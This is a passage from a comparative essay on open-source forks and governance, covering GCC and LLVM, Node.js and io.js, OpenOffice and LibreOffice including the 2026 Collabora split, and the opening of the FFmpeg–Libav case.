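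Several GCC developers told Raymond that his facts were wrong. Alexandre Oliva asked what "anti-plugins policy" he meant, since the exception was almost five years old. Taylor said the remaining problem was technical, because plugins depended on GCC's internals, which changed with every release. Taylor had once thought this acceptable but now considered it a mistake. Raymond said he would welcome correction if he had misunderstood.

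David Kastrup, another participant, defended caution on different grounds, arguing that the FSF could not easily reinstate a restriction once it had lifted it. He added that the FSF had never been able to stop companies from extending other people's compilers, only its own.

In a message quoted in Slashdot's *FSF's Richard Stallman Calls LLVM a 'Terrible Setback'* (2014), Stallman objected to LLVM itself because companies could use it as the basis for closed compilers, so every contribution to it helped them as much as it helped free software. He wrote that he would welcome a better compiler that defended freedom equally well. He acknowledged the danger that a rival might supersede GCC, but he saw an equal danger in GCC becoming a base for closed software, and said he had tried to avoid both.

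In *Stallman on GCC, LLVM, and copyleft*, Buck (2014) thought the whole argument rested on information at least five years out of date. The legal barriers to plugins were already gone, on terms that satisfied both Stallman and GCC's developers, and critics were comparing Clang's error messages with those of GCC 4.2, which was seven major releases old. He also thought competition had greatly improved both compilers.

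Buck was right about plugins, but Raymond was partly right about the policy. That same week Stallman wrote that GCC should not export its complete syntax tree, the front end's full description of a program, because this would make closed extensions easy to build. Emacs developers wanted the tree for features such as code completion. A year later the Emacs maintainer Stefan Monnier said that the only obstacle was Stallman's refusal, not the technology or GCC's licence. The FSF had adopted a narrower rule for plugins, while Stallman, its president, kept defending the broader one elsewhere.

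### How far the aim survived

The FSF kept GCC itself free. Its wider aim was to make companies that built on a free compiler share their improvements, and there it lost much of its influence. In the 2014 discussion, Jordi Gutiérrez Hermoso, a developer of the mathematical software Octave, named Apple's programming environment Xcode and Nvidia's compiler for graphics processors as closed products built on LLVM. Nvidia's compiler bothered him most because there was hardly any free software for computing on graphics processors. Kastrup mentioned Intel as a company that still wrote its own closed compiler. Intel has since rebuilt that compiler on LLVM.

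These companies do share some of their work. An LLVM developer in the LWN discussion said that none of his colleagues liked maintaining private versions, and that Apple's compiler would never support new C++ features better than the public Clang. LLVM's internals also change so quickly that private code takes a lot of work to maintain, though he admitted that employers, not developers, decide whether to share. Kuhn doubted that these pressures would be enough, since companies had kept selling closed additions to the Apache web server despite similar efforts. LLVM users therefore get many improvements that companies choose to share, but have no right to the rest.

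The FSF's rule had worked on NeXT because NeXT had no comparable alternative to GCC. Once companies could use LLVM instead, a restriction on GCC could no longer force them to publish their code.

### Licence, design or money

Apple's behaviour suggests that the licence mattered a great deal. A reader in the LWN discussion said that the last GCC version Apple officially supported on its computers was the last one before version 3 of the GPL, and Stallman blamed Apple's dislike of that licence's patent terms. Kuhn traced Apple's search for another compiler further back, to Jobs's defeat over Objective-C. But in 2005 an Apple employee offered GPL code to the FSF, so Stallman was probably right that the company's attitude hardened later.

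However, a permissive licence was not enough to produce a serious rival to GCC. In 2007 developers also revived pcc, an old compiler with a permissive licence, but it never came close to replacing GCC. LLVM's design let people use one part without the others, which attracted researchers and toolmakers who had no wish to sell closed software. Octave's developers used LLVM even though its interfaces changed so often that each release needed new compatibility checks.

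By Lattner's own account, LLVM in 2005 still lacked features it needed to be "truly useful". Apple paid to add them, which turned the design into a finished product. Apple would have had less reason to pay if the licence had required it to publish everything it built on top of LLVM.

The FSF's restriction probably did the most harm through its effect on GCC's design. Stallman denied making GCC hard to take apart, but said he had discouraged developers from separating the front end and back end into different processes. An earlier exception to the restriction might have kept more researchers and toolmakers working on GCC, but probably not Apple, which stopped adopting new versions when the licence changed.

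## Node.js and io.js: slow releases, a fork and a merger

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the web browser, mostly on servers. Its dispute was more like that over EGCS than that over LLVM. Developers left because releases were slow and one company made the decisions, and they reunited with the original project within a year.

Node.js runs JavaScript using V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser. Google updates V8 every few weeks and stops fixing old versions, whether or not Node.js has caught up. Node.js itself is small, and most of its usefulness comes from packages that other people write. There were more than 100,000 of these by the end of 2014, so a careless change to Node.js can break a lot of software that its maintainers have never seen.

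Isaac Schlueter, a former project lead, writes in *Io.js* (2014) that the cloud computing company Joyent bought the Node.js copyright and trademark from the project's creator, Ryan Dahl, in 2010. A single project lead made the final decision on changes. Schlueter took over when Dahl stepped down in January 2012, and TJ Fontaine, a Joyent employee, succeeded Schlueter in January 2014, according to InfoQ's *A Change in Leadership for Node.js* (2014).

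### The case for waiting

Fontaine explained his caution in *Building Node.js Together*, a post on the project's website. He was mainly worried about interfaces, the commands through which other programs use Node.js. Once the project had added one, he wrote, it was "incredibly hard for us to change or remove it" without breaking software that relied on it. So he wanted every new interface to have known uses, known users and a working set of tests before the project added it. The team would release a version only when its planned features met those conditions.

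Fontaine gave the example of streams, which let a program handle data piece by piece as it arrives. Fixing one bug in the streams code could easily break a user's program in a way that was hard to notice. He was arranging for Yahoo and other large users to run their own tests against new versions, so that the team could find such problems before a release. He admitted that the team should have planned version 0.12 this carefully before starting work on it.

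Users had accepted slow releases for a while. When Dare (2013) asked in *Node.js V0.12 release* when the next version was due, another user replied that there was no date. He wrote that the team always put features and performance ahead of the schedule, and that the community agreed with this because the finished releases were very stable.

But 0.12 took about two years. It came out in February 2015, though InfoQ noted that it had been described as "imminent" in January 2014. Meanwhile, the number of changes going into the code fell steadily. Schlueter said on JavaScript Jabber's *147 JSJ io.js with Isaac Schleuter and Mikeal Rogers* (2015) that people lost interest in contributing when their accepted patches never reached a release. The other guest, Mikeal Rogers, who ran the NodeConf conference and became one of the fork's organisers, later said that contributions had fallen to a five-year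 low.

The delay also created a security problem. According to Schlueter, version 0.10 used a version of the V8 engine so old that Google had stopped issuing security patches for it. Users ran it while they waited for a release that wouldn't break their programs. Rogers complained that even the new 0.12 used a version of V8 that was about six months old and no longer properly maintained. He was promoting a rival at the time, but he had a point, because a project that depends on someone else's fast-moving code can't keep its users safe just by changing slowly.

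The project had not thoroughly tested all of its slow releases, either. Version 0.12.0 was the first that had to pass all of the project's tests before release, according to the Node.js announcement. Schlueter's list of goals for the fork also included routinely passing every test, so the two sides agreed on this point.

### From private talks to a fork

On 11 July 2014 Rogers opened a private repository where contributors could discuss moving Node.js to a neutral foundation and making decisions by consensus. In August they continued in public under the name Node Forward. They kept their own copy of the code and hoped to merge their changes back into Joyent's. Six of the eight leading core contributors made up their technical committee. Of the other two, Dahl was no longer involved and Fontaine declined to join.

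Joyent's chief executive, Scott Hammond, was setting up an advisory board during the same months. On 9 October he told Rogers that the public copy, also called "node", violated Joyent's trademark. The group made the copy private as a sign of good faith. The board held its first official meeting on 23 October. At its third, on 20 November, Hammond said Joyent would defend the trademark by any legal means and asked the group to choose another name if it wanted to publish.

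Fedor Indutny, one of the most prolific contributors, did so six days later. Schlueter recalled that Indutny had suggested renaming the copy, received no reply because it was Thanksgiving week, and went ahead alone. The technical committee moved to the new project, io.js, which launched publicly in early December. By Schlueter's account, the advisory board was making progress by then. The copy was meant to be merged, but it became a rival project partly because Joyent's trademark had stopped the group from working in public under the old name.

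InfoQ's *Io.js, Node.js Fork, Plans First Release for January 2015* quoted Rogers as saying that Joyent had dropped its contributor agreement, which left Node.js and io.js free to take each other's changes, so neither had the advantage of one-way copying.

The fork released version 1.0 in January 2015. Its developers warned that the version number reflected how much had changed since the last Node.js release, not whether the software was ready for production use. They made 294 changes that month, more than Node.js had received in any month since February 2012, according to *Weekly Update* (Coren, 2015). New versions followed almost weekly.

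### The merger

In February Joyent announced plans for an independent Node.js Foundation, backed by IBM, Microsoft, PayPal and the Linux Foundation. Hammond said he wanted io.js to come back. The io.js team replied that it was eager to end the split but would not give up its progress or its open governance. It said it would vote on the foundation's rules once they were written.

The Linux Foundation wrote those rules. Its representative, Dolan, explained in *Node.js and io.js leaders are building an open, neutral Node.js Foundation* that the drafts drew on io.js's own governance rules. He also said that io.js had plenty of developers but needed a way to raise money to grow further. The name mattered too. Schlueter preferred "io.js" but acknowledged that it lacked the years of investment behind "Node.js" and that many people still didn't know what it was.

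On 13 May 2015 the technical committee agreed to join the foundation, rename its GitHub organisation "nodejs" and invite Joyent's technical team onto the committee. The minutes from io.js (2015) record six votes in favour and one vote of 0, from Indutny, who had started the fork. When a member of the public asked whether the core team could revive io.js if it later disagreed with the project's direction, those present said yes.

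Fontaine stepped down as project lead that month, and Hammond announced that a steering committee would make the technical decisions in place of a new lead. The foundation launched in mid-June (Linux Foundation, *Node.js Foundation Advances Community Collaboration, Announces New Members and Ratified Technical Governance*, 2015). Version 4.0, the first joint release, followed in September. Developers had built it from io.js's repository, deciding whether to merge, adapt or reject each change Joyent's team had made since the split. It contained the same version of V8 as the Chrome browser at the time.

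NodeSource, a company that had taken part in both projects, wrote in *Was This Trip Really Necessary?* that each side included both cautious businesses and impatient programmers, and warned against treating the dispute as a conflict between the two. It thought some members of the original team had also wanted open governance, but perhaps couldn't adopt it without seeing it work. Schlueter acknowledged that before the fork, the reformers had asked Joyent to change how it ran the project but couldn't say exactly what it should do instead.

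### Easier entry, but review for every change

The fork made it much easier to take part, but its review rules were demanding. io.js's *Collaborator Guide*, as it stood in mid-2015, laid down the following rules for "collaborators", its name for people with commit access:

- Every change had to go through a pull request, even if it came from a member of the technical committee.
- A collaborator with enough expertise to take full responsibility for the change had to review and accept it. If the author was a collaborator, a second one had to sign off.
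- The change had to wait at least 48 hours on weekdays or 72 hours over a weekend, so that people in other time zones could comment. Trivial changes could go in sooner.
- A bug fix needed a test that failed before the change and passed after it, and any change to executable code had to go through the project's automated tests.

These rules resemble those of Libav, a fork of the video software FFmpeg that also required review of every change. But io.js relaxed the way reviewers reached a decision. Rogers described this in *Healthy Open Source*, a commentary on the contribution policy that the Node.js Foundation later offered to other projects. In many projects, a change stays out until enough senior people approve it. Under the new policy, a reviewed change went in by default unless a committer objected, and the objector had to explain what would make it acceptable. If the committers couldn't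 agree, the technical committee looked for a compromise and could hold a majority vote as a last resort.

Under the policy, anyone who had made one non-trivial contribution was also supposed to receive commit access promptly. The idea came from Rod Vagg, who had tried it on a smaller project, levelup. Node.js's core never adopted levelup's exact process. According to *Growing a contributor base in modern open source*, the core kept extra steps that the project's website didn't need, because maintainers had to copy changes one at a time from the development code into the stable versions.

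Rogers argued that projects began guarding commit access when one person could do serious damage to a repository. With Git, a newer tool, other people can undo nearly any mistake. Commit access alone also didn't let anyone make releases or high-level decisions, and the technical committee could still remove a change before it shipped. This partly answers Fontaine's worry about interfaces that people had already started using. A bad change is easy to reverse before release and hard to reverse afterwards, so the project could be less strict about commits than about releases. The argument works better for honest mistakes than for sabotage, since a malicious committer would try to hide the damage.

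The leaders of the fork insisted that they were as conservative as ever about what went into Node.js. Schlueter said they were the "same bunch" who had been blocking new features for years. He described a comparison function that, because of an obvious bug, treated an empty list and an empty object as equal. Fixing the bug could have broken programs that relied on the wrong answer, so the developers left that behaviour alone and added a second, stricter function.

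They also used version numbers to show programmers which updates were supposed to be safe. Under a convention called semantic versioning, a change that might break existing programs must raise the first number, as from 1.7 to 2.0. New features raise the second number, and repairs raise the third.

Fontaine's worry about interfaces still proved justified. At the meeting where they voted to join the foundation, the committee members discussed dropping an old setting, NODE_PATH, but found that people kept inventing new uses for it and decided only to discourage it in the documentation. They also had to remove a newer interface for allocating memory because the next V8 would no longer support it. According to the minutes, they were relieved that it hadn't been around for long. Keeping up with V8 brought security fixes, but it also meant Google's decisions could force Node.js to break its users'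 programs.

### How many people joined

The number of contributors rose sharply. io.js had 23 active committers by February 2015, after adding six in one week. The joint project had more than 40 core committers when it released version 4.0, according to Node.js (2015), and 52 by the end of the year. In October 2015 alone, 77 people contributed to the core, 46 of them for the first time. Rogers later put the monthly figure at more than 100.

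Figures for the period before the fork are less certain. Rogers wrote only that Node.js once had "just a few committers". In a year-end announcement, Node.js (2015) claimed growth from 8 to more than 400 contributors in eight months. But io.js already had 23 committers before those eight months began, and the 400 included everyone with commit rights to any part of the project. A post quoted in the forum thread *Meteor vs. node.js on how open it is to the community* reported a smaller rise, from 14 people with commit access to 87 in a year and a half.

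Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway, because the number of users was doubling every year. But the number of users had also been growing while contributions fell, so popularity alone can't explain the recovery. The new policy and regular releases probably explain much of it. None of these figures measures whether Node.js became more reliable or more secure.

### Stability as an option

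The merged project still had to serve companies that wanted their software to change as little as possible. It did this with long-term support releases, which it maintains for years without adding changes that would break existing programs. NodeSource's *Essential Steps* describes the 2015 plan, in which one version would enter long-term support every October, stay there for 18 months, and then receive 12 months of maintenance. A faster line would continue beside it, with a new major version every six months.

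Vagg's *Node.js 0.12.8 (LTS)* explained that a version in long-term support could receive bug fixes, security updates, documentation, updates to its package manager and certain performance improvements shown not to break anything. During maintenance, it would get only critical fixes and documentation. Long-term support covered Joyent's old versions, and 0.12 was due to be supported until the end of 2016. It did not cover the io.js releases, so people who had adopted the fork had to move to the merged version to get official long-term support.

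Rogers told Mobily in *Interview with Mikeal Rogers* that io.js's policies now governed regular releases and new contributions, while Joyent's cautious approach continued in long-term support. Under Joyent, every user had waited for the same cautious release. Now each user could choose how much change to accept, and contributors could ship their work without waiting for the most cautious users. Withdrawing an interface also did less harm, because anyone who depended on it could stay on an older version for up to two and a half years while rewriting their software.

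This choice created work for the maintainers, who had to fix several versions at once. NodeSource expected particular trouble with old versions of V8 that Google's developers had long since abandoned, the same problem that had made 0.10 unsafe. The long-term support group included people from IBM, Joyent, NodeSource and StrongLoop. Some of these companies sold support for Node.js, so they had a commercial reason to help with maintenance that volunteers might find dull.

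### Ayo.js

Node.js split again in August 2017, this time over conduct. Several contributors had complained about Vagg, by then a member of the technical steering committee. TechCentral.ie's *Node.js forks again, over political dispute* reported that they objected to his tweet recommending an article critical of codes of conduct, and claimed that he had interfered with moderation. The committee voted on whether to remove him and whether to ask him to resign. According to its statement, carried by JavaScript Weekly, ten of the thirteen members voted, and six of those ten opposed each measure.

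Four committee members resigned, and critics of the decision started a fork called Ayo.js. The people who left wanted a protective rule enforced more strictly and had no complaint about the speed of releases. Ayo.js was nearly identical to Node.js, so users had little practical reason to switch, and the fork was short-lived. Io.js, by contrast, had taken most of the leading developers with it and offered newer code that people wanted. The Ayo.js protest still had some effect, because the steering committee promised to work with the foundation on clearer standards of accountability for its members.

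### The schedule of 2026

The release plan from the merger lasted ten years. In July 2025 Rafael Gonzaga, a member of the steering committee, proposed changing it, and the project announced the change in March 2026. From version 27, due in April 2027, Node.js will have one major release a year instead of two, and every major release, instead of only the even-numbered ones, will enter long-term support the following October.

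Node.js's *Evolving the Node.js Release Schedule* (2026) gives two main reasons for revising the schedule. Hardly anyone used the odd-numbered versions, since most users waited for long-term support. And the volunteers who do most of the maintenance could no longer keep up with security fixes for four or five versions at once. James Snell, who had proposed the original plan, supported revising it because he had based it on how companies adopted software a decade earlier.

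Some users wanted new features sooner. InfoQ's *Node.js Moves to One Major Release Per Year, Starting with Node 27* (2026) quoted Kevin Lentin, who worked at a large corporation that used only long-term support versions but installed each update very quickly. Lentin expected even a year's wait to be painful unless maintainers copied new features into the supported version. The project is adding alpha releases for early testing, which may contain breaking changes and are not meant for production use. They come out during the six months before each major version. The first series was scheduled to begin in October 2026.

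So the fast release line that io.js's developers had fought for attracted contributors but few users, and the project has now made it part of a yearly cycle. This is still very different from how Joyent worked, because the release dates are fixed in advance and each new version will contain a V8 no more than about six months old.

Review is under strain as well. *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) summarises a meeting in London in April 2026 where contributors discussed the shortage of people to review changes. They considered letting people review and build trust without first receiving commit access, although io.js had deliberately joined reviewing and commit access. They also debated code written with AI, after someone used an AI coding agent to produce a very large pull request. Suggestions included requiring a short design document and a maintainer's agreement before anyone submits a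 large change, and a pledge from the human contributor to take full responsibility for it. Rogers had expected new contributors to become reviewers and help with the extra work they brought, but an AI agent lets one person submit far more code without adding anyone to review it.

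## OpenOffice and LibreOffice: a fork that took the developers

Node.js and io.js merged within a year, but OpenOffice.org and LibreOffice, two versions of a free office suite, have been separate since 2010. Most of the active developers ended up with the fork, LibreOffice, while the original kept its well-known name and many users. Progress on the original was slow under each of its three successive owners, Sun, Oracle and the Apache Software Foundation, but for a different reason each time, so the case is more complicated than a slow project losing to a fast one.

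### Sun's rules and the patches outside them

Sun Microsystems bought the German company StarDivision in 1999 and published the code of its office suite, StarOffice, as OpenOffice.org the following year. Outside contributors had to sign an agreement that made Sun joint owner of the copyright in their work. Sun used this ownership to continue selling StarOffice as a closed version of the same program, whereas the FSF collected copyrights to keep GCC free.

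Sun also wanted a written specification for each new feature, and testers had to approve the work before it went into the main code. These rules made sense because businesses paid for StarOffice and expected it to work, and translators and manual writers needed to know what a feature would do before it appeared. But a volunteer could spend longer on the procedure than on programming the patch, and then had to wait for Sun's employees to deal with it.

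Developers at the Linux company Novell, including Michael Meeks, collected changes that Sun had refused or not got round to. Their patch set became known as Go-oo. OpenOffice.org with these patches could open more kinds of file than Sun's version and handled Microsoft's formats better. Go-oo's maintainers started again from each new OpenOffice.org release and reapplied their patches, so it was not quite a fork. Debian, Ubuntu and openSUSE all built their packages with the patches, so many Linux users who thought they had Sun's program were already running code that had never passed through Sun's procedure.

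### Oracle, the Document Foundation and Apache

Oracle completed its purchase of Sun in January 2010. Brockmeier (2011), in *LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice.org one year later*, reported that little happened to OpenOffice.org afterwards and that nobody outside Oracle knew its plans for the project. Contributors had also grown tired of waiting for a promised foundation that no single company would control.

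On 28 September 2010 a group of OpenOffice.org contributors announced their own foundation, the Document Foundation, and a fork called LibreOffice, which included the Go-oo patches. They invited Oracle to join and to donate the OpenOffice.org name, but Oracle did neither. In October Louis Suarez-Potts told the foundation's members on OpenOffice.org's community council that their role there had become "untenable and impossible", and that they could leave either the foundation or the council.

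LibreOffice had its first stable release four months after the split and planned two major releases a year. Meeks wanted the project to welcome every contribution and to replace the build system, which made the code hard to work on. Within six months, more than 150 new people contributed code. When the foundation asked for €50,000 to register itself in Germany, more than 2,000 donors gave it in eight days. By September 2011, according to Brockmeier, most if not all Linux distributions had switched without serious trouble. Go-oo probably made the switch easier, since several distributions had been shipping much of the same code for years.

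On 1 June 2011, Oracle proposed handing OpenOffice.org to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open source projects. The name and web address went with the code. IBM, which had its own office suite based on OpenOffice.org, supported the move and later supplied many of the developers. The Document Foundation still resents the move, complaining in *Let's put an end to the speculation* (2026) that companies that had once supported OpenOffice.org created "a project to kill LibreOffice".

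The new project had to move everything to Apache's systems and replace parts whose licences Apache did not allow. Its first release came out in May 2012, when LibreOffice had been making regular releases for more than a year. Critics sometimes exaggerated the delay. Rob Weir of the Apache project corrected Brockmeier's article, pointing out that the project did have an issue tracker and had added 16 committers. Another reader replied that only five people had made commits since the code was imported a month earlier, 71 in total, while 69 people had made 1,392 commits to LibreOffice in the previous 30 days.

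### Caution, control or neglect

Sun's specifications and tests were cautious rules, but its contributor agreement was mostly about control. The agreement may have made the licence easier to defend in court, but in practice it mainly let only Sun sell the whole program as a closed product. The two kinds of rule put off the same contributors, so it is hard to tell how many objected to each. Meeks (2026), in *Stuff Michael Meeks is doing*, names a third grievance, that people who did the work often had no part in the decisions. Meeks helped lead the fork, so this is one side's account, but it fits the foundation's rules, under which contributors elect the board.

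Contributors put up with Sun's procedure for years and used Go-oo to get around it. They left eight months after Oracle took over, when they had lost confidence that Oracle would do anything with the project. This timing suggests that caution was not the main cause of the fork.

Meeks also published a list of the 30 people with the most commits to LibreOffice's main repository, including the years before the fork. Five of them worked for Sun or Oracle and made their last commit in 2011. LWN's later count of developers at Apache includes none of the five. Some experienced developers therefore seem to have dropped out of both projects after Oracle stopped paying for the work.

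The fork's developers gave up the contributor agreement and Sun's specifications, but they still checked new code. By late 2011 they were setting up Gerrit, a system in which people review changes before they are merged. It is hard to say whether users lost any reliability. One reader of Brockmeier's article complained that recent versions of both suites crashed several times an hour, while another found LibreOffice quite stable and nicer than before.

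So this fork suggests that people stop tolerating a demanding procedure once they doubt that anyone is still carrying it out. It is only weak evidence that strict review drives developers away.

### A licence that let only one side copy

Sun's contributor agreement had one more effect. Because Oracle had inherited rights to nearly all the code, it could allow Apache to publish OpenOffice under a new licence without asking each contributor. This opened the way to one-way copying, which came about in the following steps:

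1. OpenOffice.org and LibreOffice both began under the LGPL, a milder relative of the GPL. It lets closed programs use the code but keeps changes to the code itself under copyleft.
2. Apache released its version of OpenOffice under its own permissive licence.
3. LibreOffice's developers could therefore take any OpenOffice change they liked and distribute it as part of a copyleft program.
4. OpenOffice could not do the same in return, because Apache does not allow copyleft source code in its releases.
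5. Nobody could waive the restriction for LibreOffice as a whole, because its contributors had kept their copyrights. Apache would have needed permission from each author.

Apache could have made an exception to its policy, but OpenOffice would then have lost its permissive licence, which was one of the main attractions for IBM.

The imbalance annoyed people on the OpenOffice side. In *An open letter to Apache OpenOffice*, LWN reader NYKevin (2020) quoted a complaint that LibreOffice "constantly and consistently" took OpenOffice's contributions and should release its own under both licences. NYKevin answered that OpenOffice had switched licences while LibreOffice kept the one it had. That is roughly right, though LibreOffice later added the Mozilla Public License, another mild copyleft licence, which it could do by rebuilding on the code Apache had released under a permissive licence.

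LibreOffice also adopted OpenOffice's sidebar, a panel of formatting controls that came from IBM's suite. After that, OpenOffice had less and less worth taking. In LWN's *Comments on "Development activity in LibreOffice and OpenOffice"* (2015), one reader checked how LibreOffice's developers had handled a page of 50 OpenOffice changes. They had merged 28% unchanged, handled 42% differently and ignored or rejected the other 30%. A second reader found that, in the 42%, LibreOffice's version was almost always older. For instance, LibreOffice had made its equivalent of OpenOffice's latest FreeBSD operating system update more than four years earlier.

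This sample is small, and a reader put it together in passing, but it suggests that one-way copying probably did not decide the contest. FFmpeg gained much more from a similar advantage by merging the work of its rival Libav daily. LibreOffice was already far ahead, and OpenOffice produced little.

The permissively licensed project lost here, whereas LLVM, also permissively licensed, gained on GCC. In both cases the licence attracted a large company that wanted to keep some of its work closed. Apple kept paying for LLVM's development, while IBM gradually lost interest in OpenOffice.

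### Counting the developers

In March 2015, LWN (2015) compared the two repositories over the previous twelve months. OpenOffice had 381 changesets (groups of edits submitted together) from 16 developers. LibreOffice had 22,134 changesets from 268 developers, averaging more in a week than OpenOffice had all year.

Changesets are a crude measure because a single changeset can correct a spelling mistake or rewrite an entire feature. LibreOffice's developers also spent much of their time tidying old code, which produces many small changes. Lines of code are no better, since one person accounted for 88% of the lines changed in OpenOffice, mostly by updating translations. But differences in working habits can't explain why LibreOffice had 268 developers and OpenOffice only 16.

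OpenOffice also depended on one employer. Its four most active developers all worked for IBM and made about 60% of the changes. LibreOffice relied heavily on two companies, with Red Hat making 38% of the changes and Collabora almost 30%. However, the 82% of its developers who had no known employer made 23% of the changes. LWN noted that OpenOffice had made two releases in the year, while LibreOffice usually made at least one a month.

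Jonas Gamalielsson and Björn Lundell had reached a similar conclusion in 2014 in *Sustainability of Open Source Software Communities Beyond a Fork*. They compared commit records from before and after the split to see who stayed, who left and how long new people remained active, and collected LibreOffice contributors' accounts of their experiences. They found no sign of stagnation in LibreOffice 33 months after the fork. The contributors described their community as supportive, diverse and independent, but people who had chosen to join it might be expected to say so. The commit records are stronger evidence because they include those who left.

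### A name that outlasted its developers

OpenOffice remained popular with the public. By April 2014 people had downloaded the Apache version more than 100 million times. Most Linux users got LibreOffice from their distributor without choosing it, but Windows users had to look for a free office suite by name, and "OpenOffice" was the name they knew. One participant in LWN's discussion thought OpenOffice was at least as strong a brand as LibreOffice. Another, who used LibreOffice, still called it "OpenOffice" in conversation because the new name was awkward to say.

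These users depended on developers who could no longer fix security holes promptly. In April 2015 the project disclosed a flaw in the code that opened documents from a Korean word processor. A malicious file could crash the program and perhaps take control of the computer. LibreOffice had already released a fix. OpenOffice's developers advised people to delete the faulty component by hand and did not publish a corrected version until late October. The advice probably reached few of the people who had downloaded the program because they recognised its name.

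In 2015 the Linux developer Christian Schaller published an open letter asking Apache to direct people to LibreOffice instead of OpenOffice (LWN, *Schaller*, 2015). OpenOffice's chair, Jan Iversen, had recently resigned, partly because others in the project resisted his attempt to cooperate with LibreOffice. The Document Foundation made a similar request in 2020, also without success.

Security problems led the project to discuss shutting down in 2016. In July it disclosed another flaw, this time in the presentation program, before it had a fix ready. At the start of September the new chair, Dennis Hamilton, opened a discussion titled *What Would OpenOffice Retirement Involve?* He called retirement a serious possibility because about half a dozen volunteers were keeping the project going and he saw no supply of capable developers to help them. His outline covered what would happen to the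 code, the downloads and the name. Other volunteers objected, and the project continued, releasing a corrected version in October.

OpenOffice still exists, but its last release with substantial new features, version 4.1, dates from April 2014. Later releases, up to 4.1.16 in November 2025, have mainly fixed bugs and security holes. In 2024 Apache's security team listed three OpenOffice problems that had been open for over a year.

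Office programs need continual repair, because they open files from strangers and attackers keep finding holes in old code. A project that hardly changes can look cautious, and some users may have preferred OpenOffice for that reason, since it spared them the faults that come with new features. But new users kept choosing OpenOffice for its name long after the project had lost the developers who could protect them.

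### The Document Foundation and Collabora

LibreOffice's foundation split with its largest contributor, Collabora, in 2026. Meeks runs the part of Collabora that sells products based on LibreOffice. Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* that the foundation had revoked the membership of about 30 people who worked for Collabora or had contracts with it. Anyone may contribute code to LibreOffice, but only members can vote or stand in elections for the board, which controls the trademark and the money.

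The foundation bases its case on German nonprofit law. Its spokesman, Italo Vignoli, said that earlier boards had awarded paid development work to companies whose people sat on the board. He said they had also let companies use the LibreOffice trademark for free to sell the program in Apple's and Microsoft's app stores. An audit in 2023 raised concerns, and another in 2024 confirmed them. According to an email that a former board member made public, the first audit found that the foundation had misused €20,599.62. If the authorities withdrew its nonprofit status, the foundation could face back taxes and penalties that might ruin it.

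In January 2026 the board adopted new bylaws that require members to resign if they are affiliated with an organisation involved in a legal claim for endangering the foundation. The membership committee can remove members who refuse, and they may not reapply for at least three years. Five directors voted in favour and one against. The foundation did not count the vote of Simon Phipps, the board's deputy chair, because he had attached a condition to it. Vignoli called the removals "a necessary evil".

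Collabora gave its side in *TDF ejects its core developers*, first published on 1 April and updated through the month. It said the foundation had punished more than thirty people for decisions that a few colleagues had made years earlier, in good faith and on the legal advice of the time. No Collabora employee had sat on the board for over two years. Thorsten Behrens, a former director who now works for Collabora, told Brockmeier that the board ended the trademark arrangement in 2022, as soon as it learned of the possible legal problem. On the paid work, Meeks had said in 2023 that directors took no part in decisions on contracts their companies were bidding for, and that Collabora had won only about seven of its 24 bids.

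People at Collabora also suspected a political motive, because the foundation had removed a large group of voters shortly before they could vote. The board's term had expired in February, and the election was overdue. Meeks attributed the removals to fear of the electorate, and Behrens called them a power grab.

Vignoli said the restrictive measures, including the decision on membership, had helped the foundation pass a third audit. Collabora replied that this audit was finished in 2025 and didn't mention expelling anyone. The foundation hasn't published any of the audits, so outsiders can't check either claim. Brockmeier thought the foundation had real problems to solve but doubted that it needed to remove everyone connected with Collabora. A ban on directors voting on their employers' contracts, or on company staff joining the board, would have dealt with the conflicts of interest more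 directly, because ordinary members don't decide on contracts or trademark licences.

The bylaw is still a cautious rule, and it addresses the danger that drove LibreOffice's founders away from Oracle, that one company would have too much power over the project. Vignoli (2026), in *Today, we are celebrating sixteen years of LibreOffice's independence*, again defended a structure in which no single company can control the community. In April he had gone further, saying that a foundation even partly governed by people from its largest commercial contributor was a subsidiary. Collabora compared its position to that of contributors in 2010, who also had no say over a project they were building.

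### Since April

Collabora said it would move its work to its own code review server and build a smaller, simpler Collabora Office, without the database program or the parts written in Java. It would still contribute to LibreOffice "where that makes sense", but no longer saw much reason to invest heavily in it. This amounts to a fork, and Brockmeier called it one. In July Christine Hall reviewed the new program as a competitor to LibreOffice and Microsoft Office (Hall (2026), in *Collabora Office 26.04 Takes On Open Source's Office Disrupter Wannabes*). By November Collabora's community page offered downloads for Windows, Mac, Linux and Android and listed regular public meetings. Tor Lillqvist, one of the five people with the most commits in LibreOffice's history, had made the most recent change that same day.

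The foundation had prepared for the split by hiring its own programmers. It received almost €2 million in donations in 2025, so it could afford several. In the twelve months before the split, Collabora's 47 developers made 43% of the changes to LibreOffice and the foundation's eight made 37%. *State of the Project* (Vignoli, 2026) attributes 41% of the changes in the year to September 2026 to the foundation's developers, who by then numbered 11, 37% to seven companies combined, and 22% to volunteers. Half of that year fell before the split, so the companies' share has probably dropped further than these figures show.

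Sun's critics could take most of the active developers with them because Oracle had stopped competing for those developers. The Document Foundation can pay people to stay, which makes it easier to enforce a rule that its biggest contributor rejects but also makes LibreOffice more dependent on a small paid staff. Eleven people now make two-fifths of the changes, and seven of the ten most prolific programmers in the project's history work for Collabora.

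Users have shown no sign of leaving LibreOffice. Linuxiac's *LibreOffice Downloads Hit an All-Time High in 2025* (2026) reports 44.8 million downloads in the year before the split. Saunders's *LibreOffice project and community recap* (2026) reports 9.4 million downloads of version 26.8 in its first eight weeks, all after the split. But OpenOffice's downloads also stayed high for years after most of its developers had left. If LibreOffice has been weakened, late security fixes and a growing backlog of bugs would probably show it before a drop in downloads did.

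## FFmpeg and Libav: strict review against fast merging

Libav, which split from the video software FFmpeg in 2011, had stricter rules than the original project, whereas the rivals in most of the disputes so far had looser ones. Libav required a second developer to review every change, while FFmpeg accepted far more features and copied nearly everything Libav produced. Debian shipped Libav for about four years, but Libav's developers fixed security holes more slowly than FFmpeg's and eventually abandoned the project.

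### Why so many programs depend on one library

A video file contains pictures and sound compressed by a method called a codec. There are hundreds of codecs, many of them proprietary, and few companies want to write a decoder for each, so most use a library that someone else maintains. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) lists Google Chrome and the media players VLC, MPlayer and xine among the programs that use FFmpeg. Libav began with the same code, so at first a program could use either.

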